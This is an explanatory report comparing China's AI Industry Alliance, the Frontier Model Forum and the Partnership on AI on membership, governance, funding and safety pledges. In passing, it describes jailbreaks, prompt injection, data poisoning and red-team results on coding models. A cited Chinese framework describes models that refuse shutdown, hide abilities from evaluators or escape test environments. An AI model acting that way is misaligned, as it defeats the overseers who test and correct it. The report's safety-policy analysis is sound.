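# China's AI Industry Alliance, the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI compared

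## The three bodies and their members

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and the Partnership on AI (PAI) are organisations through which AI companies work together, partly on safety. AIIA is a Chinese alliance of more than 1,400 companies, universities and institutes. FMF is a non-profit whose six members are all large US companies. PAI is also a US non-profit, but most of its 142 partners are charities, universities, media organisations and other bodies that do not sell AI. The main question for this comparison is whether competing developers can use any of the three to coordinate on the gravest risks of their most capable models.

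Such models are usually called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next, and the set of companies at the frontier changes too. The risks in question are severe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks at the centre of the forum's work.

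Frontier safety coordination is joint work by competing developers to find, limit and respond to these risks. Rivals cooperate partly because each company sees only some of the danger. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") may well defeat another's, and a group that tries to steal one company's model can try another company's afterwards. Rivals also cooperate because a developer that holds a model back for more testing loses ground to competitors that release theirs, whereas nobody loses ground if all of them keep to the same minimum. These reasons apply only to companies that build such models, and they are much weaker if an important developer stays outside, so it matters a good deal who belongs.

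### Founding and purpose

PAI is the oldest of the three. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind formed it in 2016, according to TechNode's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group* (2018). They founded it to work out best practices for AI, improve public understanding of the technology and give people an open platform to discuss its effects on society. By October 2018, according to PAI's own announcement, it had three working groups, on labour and the economy, on safety-critical AI, and on fairness, transparency and accountability. PAI focused on AI's effect on people in general, and the risks of the most powerful models were at most a small part of that.

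AIIA followed in October 2017. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Luong and Arnold (2021) describe it as a means of carrying out the State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The AI sector had 190 industry alliances by 2019, and China's government uses such alliances to align the work of local governments, companies and universities with national priorities. AIIA was meant to connect these groups with each other and with the organisations that would use AI, and to promote cooperation and innovation among them. Two accounts of the launch differ slightly on who led it, but in both, state bodies were involved from the start. Luong and Arnold name four central government bodies, including the science and industry ministries, as leaders of the founding group.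 New America's *Translation* (2019), which relies on AIIA's own website, names the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that now serves as AIIA's secretariat.

FMF came much later and has a far narrower brief, as the only one of the three bodies founded to coordinate frontier safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 as an industry body for the safe and responsible development of frontier AI models (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). It has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information.

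### AIIA's wider work and its safety committee

AIIA still works mainly on developing an industry. Luong and Arnold counted 10 working groups in 2021. By February 2026 there were 45, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. In 2025 AIIA held 223 industry events and published 58 technical specifications and 13 research reports. It also opened working groups on agriculture and rural areas, smart ports, and companies that provide AI applications. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026) describes three more working groups that started in April 2026, on AI-native technologies, intelligent transport and autonomous driving, and intelligent terminals.

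The committees are larger than the working groups, or at least better publicized. More than 150 people met in Beijing in March 2026 to review the Data Committee's progress and set its priorities, according to SESEC's *AIIA Data Committee Convened First Plenary Meeting of 2026* (2026). Almost 200 people attended the launch of a new committee on AI in entertainment in September. Caijing's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026) lists film producers, talent agencies and law firms among its core members, along with Tencent Video, the short-video company Kuaishou, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and the AI developers SenseTime and MiniMax.

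Safety is a modest part of AIIA's work. At the February plenary, an industry ministry official called on AIIA to help build a globally competitive industry and named manufacturing as the main arena for AI. The president of CAICT then set out five tasks for the alliance in 2026, the last of which was to strengthen industry self-discipline on security and governance. Security governance is also the last of the five pillars in AIIA's own plan for the year. The order of a list is weak evidence of priority, but the names of the working groups also suggest that safety is a lesser concern.

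AIIA's interest in safety goes back to at least May 2019, when it published a draft pledge on self-discipline for the industry. Under one article, people should be able to supervise an AI system and promptly take it over. The AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge for Chinese AI companies, followed in December 2024. AIIA's Safety Governance Committee scheduled a seminar in Beijing for 17 June 2026 on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. TMTPost published the notice, *智能体时代AI安全治理研讨会将于6月17日举行* (2026), the day before. On 28 July, AIIA held another meeting on safety governance, where a speaker from the cybersecurity company Venustech presented techniques for securing agents. Venustech's own account appears in Sina's *聚焦AI智能体安全治理* (2026).

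Agents are relevant to frontier risk, since a model that acts on its own can do more damage than one that only answers questions. But the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and people at AIIA use it for a wide range of problems. The examples CAICT's president gave of new safety risks at the April plenary were data privacy and the abuse of permissions. These are real problems for any company that installs an agent, but they are much less severe than biological weapons. The official who presented the entertainment committee's plans in September heads the safety governance department of CAICT's AI institute, and the committee deals with actors' rights to their likeness, copyright and the labelling of AI-generated content. A meeting on "safety governance" at AIIA may therefore have nothing to do with the severe risks that FMF exists to address.

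### Numbers and rules of entry

AIIA has grown quickly. In mid-2019 New America counted a little over 400 members. Luong and Arnold found 567 names on the alliance's March 2020 list, when AIIA itself reported 630. In February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 members, of which 337, nearly a quarter, had joined during 2025.

The best breakdown of this membership is still from 2020, when 511 of the 567 listed members were companies, 31 were academic institutions and 21 were government entities. AIIA ranks its members as vice-chairs, board members or ordinary members, in descending order. State-owned enterprises and government entities made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, 19 percent of the board members and 9 percent of the ordinary members. The vice-chairs included China Mobile, the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, China Electronics Corporation and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation.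 They also included the private companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to New America, along with Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

Few of the members build general-purpose AI. Luong and Arnold classed 158 of the companies as focused on AI, and found that only about 2 percent of these, or roughly three, worked mainly on general-purpose tools and frameworks. This somewhat understates the alliance's technical strength, because Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance were classed separately, as companies with several lines of business. The figures also predate the boom in large language models. Even so, frontier developers can only be a small minority of the 1,439 members. An alliance that admits 337 organisations in a year is unlikely to examine the safety record of each one. Its tiers rank members after they join.

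FMF does the opposite and puts its test at the door. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three criteria:

- **Frontier capability.** A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **A track record of safety.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, that these reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a release, and that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
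- **Intention to contribute.** It must take part in FMF's workshops and activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

The requirement about delays is the most striking of these because it affects a company's commercial freedom. However, a company only has to show that a review could delay a release, which it can do without ever having delayed one.

FMF has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each had a seat on the board in the annual report that FMF published in December 2025. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, and the news list in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, with entries into 2026, shows no arrival or departure after that. The list is weaker evidence about departures, since a company could leave without an announcement. In its founding statement, FMF welcomed other developers of frontier models, and the published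 criteria include no nationality requirement. A Chinese or European company could therefore in principle apply, but the two members that the four founders have added in three years are both from the United States.

PAI is open to a much wider range of organisations. Anyone may apply at any time, the board must approve each application, and for-profit partners then make an annual charitable contribution, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The rules do not require applicants to build AI. PAI had just over 70 members in October 2018, and Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* gave the number as 142 in June 2026.

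PAI calls itself a community of academic, civil society and industry organisations, and industry is by far the smallest of the three groups. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 141 partners, about 25 of them companies. The exact number depends on how one classifies a few small consultancies and social enterprises, but companies make up less than a fifth of the partners either way. Many of the companies use AI or supply the industry, such as JPMorganChase, Mastercard, the IKEA retailer Ingka Group and the law firm A&O Shearman. Partners that are not companies include the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and the Korea AI Safety Institute.

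### Which developers belong where

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are members of FMF and partners of PAI. Anthropic, FMF's sixth member, does not appear on PAI's list. PAI therefore gives most of the leading US developers a second, broader forum in which they meet the same competitors, with civil society also present.

The accounts from 2019 to 2021 list the large Chinese developers Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance as AIIA members. None of them belongs to FMF or is a current partner of PAI. SenseTime and MiniMax are core members of AIIA's entertainment committee, so they probably belong to the alliance as well.

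Several important companies fall outside this pattern. Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral are members of neither FMF nor PAI, and have no ties to AIIA. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, three of China's best-known model developers, are also absent from FMF and PAI. It is unclear whether they belong to AIIA, since the membership list that Luong and Arnold analysed dates from March 2020, three years before DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded. AIIA's claim to be a forum for China's frontier developers depends a good deal on whether these three take part.

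Baidu, a leading developer, was for a time a member of both the Chinese alliance (AIIA) and the American partnership (PAI). On 16 October 2018 the Partnership on AI (2018) announced Baidu as its first Chinese member. Baidu's AI leaders were to join the existing working groups, and PAI said it would add more members from China. Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, said that any discussion of AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation". New America's account of June 2019 shows that Baidu was a vice-chair of AIIA in the same period.

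In 2020 Wired reported that Baidu had withdrawn from PAI, which left PAI without any Chinese member, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Baidu gave financial reasons. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, described the departure in the context of growing tension between the United States and China, but also quoted a statement in which Baidu said it shared PAI's vision and was discussing a renewal of its membership. Financial reasons alone are a weak explanation for a company of Baidu's size, but they are the only ones Baidu gave, and the political explanation, though plausible, is a guess. Baidu is not on PAI's list for 2025.

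PAI regained a link to China in 2025, though of a different kind, when Concordia AI became one of its ten new partners that year. Concordia is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that researches AI safety and advises AI companies and policymakers. It can carry ideas between China and the United States, but it does not build frontier models and cannot make commitments for the companies that do.

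In the table, AIIA's membership figure dates from February 2026 and PAI's from June 2026.

| Body | Founding year | Type of member | Number of members | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA | 2017 | Mostly companies, private and state-owned, with universities, institutes and government entities | 1,439 | Cooperation between government, industry, research and users to develop China's AI industry |
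| FMF | 2023 | Developers of frontier AI | 6 | Safety and security of frontier AI |
| PAI | 2016 | Mostly non-profit, academic and media organisations, with about 25 companies | 142 | Best practices, public understanding and open discussion of AI's effects on society |

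## Who runs and funds each body

Most of AIIA's members are companies, but its secretariat, CAICT, is a state institute. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, as CAICT notes in its introduction to CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese institutions. It started in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

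CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's views, and they contribute to policy and legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The ministry therefore has authority over AIIA through CAICT.

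### AIIA and the industry ministry

The four central government bodies behind AIIA's founding were MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator). MIIT now looks like the most important of them. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, chairs the Strategic Committee that AIIA set up in 2025. One of the committee's vice-chairs comes from the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile.

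The alliance's priorities are also very close to the ministry's. SESEC reported that at the February 2026 plenary, MIIT's Gan Xiaobin asked for breakthroughs in chips and industrial models, wider application, more international cooperation, and governance through security tools and industry self-regulation. Yu's tasks for AIIA included self-discipline, tighter links between chip and model development, a collection of valuable applications, and support for companies that expand abroad. The overlap doesn't prove that the ministry dictates AIIA's tasks, since companies want most of these things too, but AIIA shows little sign of having its own agenda.

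CAICT's staff do much of the alliance's work, and AIIA may have few or no employees of its own. A vice president of CAICT's AI institute hosted the opening of the February plenary. Wei Kai presented AIIA's annual report there as head of the alliance's General Group. According to SESEC, he spoke at the April plenary as secretary general of the ministry's AI standards committee. *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, an older set of slides by Wang on the International Telecommunication Union's site, lists both CAICT and AIIA as the speaker's affiliation and gives a CAICT email address.

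AIIA's finances are much harder to trace. The alliance does not appear to publish a charter, fee schedule or accounts, and it is unclear what members pay, if anything. Luong and Arnold wrote in 2021 that it still received financial support from the Chinese government, but they gave no amount. They explain that a Chinese industry alliance usually has a government sponsor that sets it up, supports it financially and supervises its decisions.

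AIIA also channels money to companies. Finalists in its national competitions can receive venture capital, tax benefits, research subsidies and office space. iDeepWise, which won the 2018 medical AI competition, received a cash prize of 500,000 yuan, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund, or about $4 million in total. That much money can determine whether a start-up survives, but it is very little for Alibaba or Tencent, so subsidies give AIIA hardly any influence over the large developers.

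Testing and standards probably matter more to them. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. The ministry's standards committee had issued 23 AI standards by April 2026, with another 261 proposed or under study. SESEC expects AIIA to act as a link between industry and the ministry in this work. A developer that wants a good score or influence over a standard therefore has reason to stay on good terms with CAICT.

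*Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that CAICT likely has a high degree of influence over the industry because it leads AIIA. This inference from CAICT's position is plausible, but it would be more convincing with an example of a developer that delayed or changed a model because CAICT asked.

The same ties limit what AIIA can say in public. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities when they differ from industry's. As an example, they cite its argument that authoritative third parties such as AIIA, rather than private companies, should lead the standardisation of AI chips. Frontier safety could produce a sharper conflict, because the safe course with a model that looked dangerous might be to deploy it slowly or not at all, while the ministry wants AI in as many factories as possible. An alliance whose secretary-general heads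 one of the ministry's institutes is unlikely to say publicly that the ministry is moving too fast.

CAICT discussed the loss of human control over AI in a 2023 paper on large models, and Chinese regulators have since raised the subject too, so AIIA's members do not necessarily have to keep quiet about severe risks.

### Binding rules and the state's own safety framework

AIIA's pledges are voluntary, but companies that sign them also face binding rules. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration oversees this process. These requirements apply whether or not a company belongs to the alliance, and signing an AIIA pledge does not satisfy them.

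These rules mostly concern what a model says. In February 2024, a national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260) published a technical standard for generative AI services that covers tests for bias, privacy violations and politically forbidden content. An initial draft also mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the first draft of the more authoritative national standard that followed did not mention these risks. A developer could therefore meet detailed requirements on content and still face few binding demands on the risks that matter most for frontier safety, which leaves much for voluntary pledges to cover.

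The government's non-binding guidance goes much further. TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and released it in September 2026, after editions in 2024 and 2025. The framework's stated aim is to build a practical consensus on preventing and managing AI risks. It describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators, or break out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for research into shared principles on catastrophic risks.

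The framework helps AIIA by giving industry self-discipline a role alongside government regulation and public oversight, so a developer that wants to discuss loss of control in an AIIA committee can point to an official document. But the framework came from the internet regulator's side of government, while AIIA's closest ties are to MIIT. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, helped found the alliance, but MIIT officials gave the government speeches that SESEC reported from both plenaries in 2026. AIIA's connection to the state is therefore strongest on industrial policy and standards, and probably weaker on the filing and assessment of models.

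### FMF's board, budget and dealings with government

FMF has no such chain of authority above it. It is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues and trade associations, and member companies fund it through fees, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Each voting member has the right to appoint one director. That rule appears in FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces. The Frontier Model Forum listed these directors in its latest annual report:

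| Company | Director | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
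| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Most of the six work on policy or public affairs. They are senior enough to take a proposal back to their companies, but judging by their titles, none could promise on the spot to hold back a model.

FMF's founders originally planned to bring in outsiders as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to help guide strategy and priorities. A 2024 version of Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still said that a global advisory board would inform FMF's work. The current version mentions only the operating board, which consists of representatives of the six member companies. FMF may still consult outsiders informally, and its working groups on biosafety include external experts.

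The organisation is small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The tax return shows that membership dues supplied all but $1,096 of the revenue in the first of these years, when FMF spent only about $1 million. Four founders paying $500,000 each would produce the 2024 figure, and six members paying the same would produce the 2025 figure, so the annual fee is probably $500,000. FMF hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024. Programmes took between 55 and 61 percent of its spending over the two years, and administration took most of the rest. (The AI Safety Fund, a research fund that FMF now manages, also has philanthropic donors.)

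If all members do pay the same fee, losing one would cut FMF's income by a sixth. The companies can easily afford the fee, but FMF would have trouble replacing the lost income because so few companies qualify for membership. The tax return lists four of the five voting directors at the time as independent, which for tax purposes means roughly that FMF did not pay them or do business with them. But all four represented member companies, and that tie matters if FMF ever has to criticise a member.

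FMF deals with the US government on a voluntary basis. At a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 May 2026, it distinguished information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a public authority that something has gone wrong. FMF shares information but is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to its slides (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). It also advised against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Both points are sensible, since companies may share less if every exchange creates a legal duty, but they also suit companies that would prefer lighter obligations.

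Three weeks later FMF's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that he would refrain from lobbying for specific policy measures (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He nevertheless urged policymakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of building new ones, and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He added that many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels with the government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government can therefore reach these companies without FMF. FMF's particular contribution is to let the companies share information with each other.

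FMF has chosen a policy against lobbying, although American law allows a 501(c)(6) to lobby. The policy partly addresses an early worry. In Fortune (2023), an interviewee discussed the risk that industry might virtually co-write lax rules, and said it was up to policymakers to prevent this. Staying out of legislative fights makes FMF look more credible as a source of technical advice, but the policy also keeps it from campaigning for a law that would bind its own members, or developers such as xAI that have not joined. FMF is independent of the state, but its money and its entire board come from the companies it would have to restrain.

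### PAI's mixed board

PAI is an independent 501(c)(3), the American category for charities, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). This status requires PAI to serve the public, whereas a 501(c)(6) may serve its members' shared business interests. The status also makes gifts to PAI tax-deductible, which helps PAI raise money from foundations and individuals in addition to its for-profit partners' annual contributions. PAI can therefore pay its staff without relying solely on AI developers.

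Companies have more influence on the board than the list of partners suggests. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, in a version from before the latest change of chair, lists directors from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. These companies held about half the seats, although companies make up a far smaller share of PAI's partners. The other directors came from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Microsoft's director was Natasha Crampton, who also represents the company at FMF.

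PAI has since moved somewhat further from the developers. It announced that Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, had taken over as chair from Jerremy Holland of Apple. PAI says three directors who joined in August 2025 brought expertise in policy, workers' rights and responsible technology. That October it also set up an expert council, whose purposes include supporting its independence, according to a headline in PAI's *Workstream*. The council only advises and cannot outvote the board, but it would make it harder for companies to steer PAI's published work unnoticed.

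The digital rights group Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020, complaining that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking and that PAI had not changed its member companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society groups systematically. This was one organisation's judgement, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which has similar concerns about technology, remains a partner. But a more varied board does not necessarily give PAI more influence over companies. Directors from outside the industry can stop companies from writing PAI's guidance to suit themselves, but they cannot make developers follow it.

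PAI's broad membership may weaken its influence over developers. Directors who work on civil liberties, journalism or employment have good reasons to spend PAI's time on those subjects, and a developer is unlikely to discuss a dangerous capability or a security flaw in front of a bank and a broadcaster. If a developer disliked PAI's demands, it could leave, as Baidu did, losing little more than a place in the discussion while depriving PAI of the developer's contribution.

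## What each body publishes and asks of its members

AIIA's safety work is mainly pledges and model tests, while FMF publishes technical papers and funds research, and PAI writes guidance. A company can ignore most of this without penalty. The documents differ greatly in how precisely they describe what a developer should do about a dangerous model, which matters because nobody can check whether a company has kept a vague promise.

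### AIIA's pledges

AIIA's draft joint pledge, opened for comment in May 2019, had 18 articles, most of them about values such as fairness, privacy and human dignity. In New America's translation, signatories promised to carry out ethical reviews, help build industry supervision and keep studying the potential risks of AI. No article named a test that a system had to pass before release.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that the draft pledge and the recommendations of AIIA's working groups in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, companies have a reason to care about the wording of even an unenforced AIIA pledge, because the government may later turn it into law.

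The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (December 2024) are more practical and read like a checklist for managers. In the English text, signatories first promise to put someone in charge of safety, set up a specialised team and manage risks throughout development and deployment. They also promise to set their own "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate measures when they release a model openly.

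Under the second commitment, companies promise to red-team their models (deliberately try to make them fail or cause harm) before each release or update. For large models, they give priority to reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The list does not include biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, so a company could run every test AIIA names without finding out whether its model helps people build weapons.

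The third and fourth commitments cover ordinary security. Companies agree to watch for data poisoning (corrupt examples planted in training data), encrypt data, run regular penetration tests and prepare for emergencies. The fifth commits them to disclosing their safety measures and telling the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks. The sixth commits them to research on frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied AI, which acts through robots and other machines.

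Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Moonshot did not sign. The signatures show that DeepSeek and Zhipu take part in the alliance's main safety initiative, but signing does not prove that a company belongs to AIIA.

CAICT's president released the 2025 Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now also commits companies to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and prevent it in high-risk scenarios. A new seventh commits them to take part in international dialogue on safety, share their experience of managing risks and help narrow the gap in AI skills between countries.

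The addition on misuse is an improvement, but the Framework never defines a high-risk scenario. At the same event, CAICT's president warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so CAICT had specific dangers in mind but left them out of the text. The version that CnAISDA released also drops the references to agents, embodied AI and "uncontrollable elements" from the sixth commitment, which makes it weaker on AI that escapes its developers' control.

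### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

Developers from several countries made the Seoul Commitments at an AI summit in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold. They agreed to publish all this in a frontier AI framework, a written policy that states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.

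The table sets AIIA's text against those three demands, with the 2025 changes included.

| Commitment | Set risk thresholds? | No deployment above them? | Published framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams and risk management | Partly: companies choose their own "baselines" | No | No |
| 2. Model testing | No | No: tests precede release, but no result prevents it | No |
| 3. Data security | No | No | No |
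| 4. Infrastructure security | No | No | No |
| 5. Transparency | No | No | Partly: companies disclose safety measures in a form they choose |
| 6. Frontier safety research and misuse | No | No | No: companies publish research findings |
| 7. International cooperation (2025) | No | No | No |
| Seoul Commitments | Yes | Yes, in the extreme case | Yes |

Singer finds "strong similarity" between the two pledges and thinks that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Both include red-teaming, transparency and a formal structure for safety inside the company, sometimes in identical words. But the Chinese version lacks the Seoul text's thresholds, which could stop a release. Singer notes this difference and suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when China's government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), published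 in January 2026, also omits the thresholds, summarising the Seoul Commitments as a promise to develop AI responsibly and complete specified tests before release.

In other respects AIIA asks for more. Its clauses on data and infrastructure are more detailed than Seoul's, and it has a specific line on open-source releases. That line matters in China because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of leading models and cannot recall them afterwards. But the "appropriate" measures it asks for could mean almost anything, including a short warning in the model's documentation.

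A strict commitment also has little effect if companies don't keep it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by Elmgren, Singer and Guest, calls compliance with the Seoul Commitments patchy worldwide and states that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Three Chinese companies had signed by April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

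A November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, as having published a framework and begun to implement it. This more favourable account is compatible with that of Elmgren and colleagues if Zhipu published its framework late, or if they counted only full implementation. The table also rates Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and lists the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed the other pledge, so only AIIA's weaker one covers them.

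### Signatures and disclosures

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on what they were doing, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementing the pledge, although the pledge has no binding enforcement.

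In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed practices under the six commitments. CAICT counts 43 practices, on topics such as safety team organisation, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response, but does not name the companies. Concordia AI reviewed the website where CAICT and AIIA presented the results and found brief summaries of common practices that were "relatively generic" and gave little insight into individual companies. The total of 43 is consistent with this, since there would have been 108 practices if every company had described one under each commitment.

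An outsider therefore cannot use the disclosures to compare, say, Alibaba's red-teaming with Tencent's, or to learn which results would make either company delay a model. CAICT does not appear to have checked the disclosures either. Its report recommends third-party cooperation and testing in controlled environments as future ways to verify them.

The same report suggests that Chinese practice on frontier risk still needs much development. CAICT cites Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as an example of the basic limits a company should set. It gives no Chinese equivalent for the level of frontier risk a company should accept, and instead cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties deployment to a model's assessed risk.

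The number of signatories rose to 22 by July 2025 and was still 22 in January 2026. The five additions were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of general-purpose models, so adding them did little to extend the pledge's coverage of frontier AI development in China.

There is only weak evidence that DeepSeek stayed out of the 2025 Commitments Framework, which would be a significant retreat by one of China's best-known developers. AI Frontiers describes the company as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", but the Framework as CnAISDA released it lists no companies. CnAISDA's members launched it in their own name, and the founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. When Concordia AI described the new website, it counted the five additions on top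 of the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

Most likely, DeepSeek remained a signatory of the 2024 pledge and no company separately signed the Framework. CAICT said at the Framework's launch that it would work with "signatory companies" to put it into practice, which suggests that CAICT regarded the pledge's signatories as already committed to the Framework. The Framework could instead be a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. That would explain the missing signatures, but the text consists of commitments and describes itself as a code of conduct. It is unclear whether DeepSeek was among the 18 companies that disclosed their practices.

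### What AIIA tests for

The commitments do not define "safety" or "red-teaming", and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western readers have misunderstood both terms. It cites Chinese standards released in March 2025 that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 original signatories contributed to these standards, and China Media Project concludes that the commitments probably use "safety" in the same sense, which puts political security first.

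The overlap in companies doesn't prove this, since any large Chinese developer has to follow the content rules and would naturally want a say in them. The clauses on data poisoning and penetration tests also have little to do with censorship. But the criticism is partly fair, because AIIA does not say what red-teaming must cover. A company could therefore keep its promise with the same question bank it needs for the censors.

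The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) reports that people in the Chinese industry reject this kind of criticism because Chinese companies have their own methods of reducing risk and Western standards are the wrong measure for them. This reply is reasonable where countries disagree about acceptable speech, but much less convincing for biological weapons, which are equally dangerous under any country's standards.

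AIIA's tests also concentrate on content. In April 2024, CAICT and the alliance launched the AI Safety Benchmark, which they developed with more than 30 organisations. It has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The items cover basic legal and political limits, data security, and social ethics. CAICT presents the benchmark as a test of content safety and cites the work of FMF and the American evaluator METR as examples of testing for dangerous capabilities.

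For example, CAICT and Ant Group found in a joint test that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and they called this a "new type of content security risk". ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reported the finding in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

CAICT has gone further on cybersecurity, testing 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in 2025 with more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent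 of the time.

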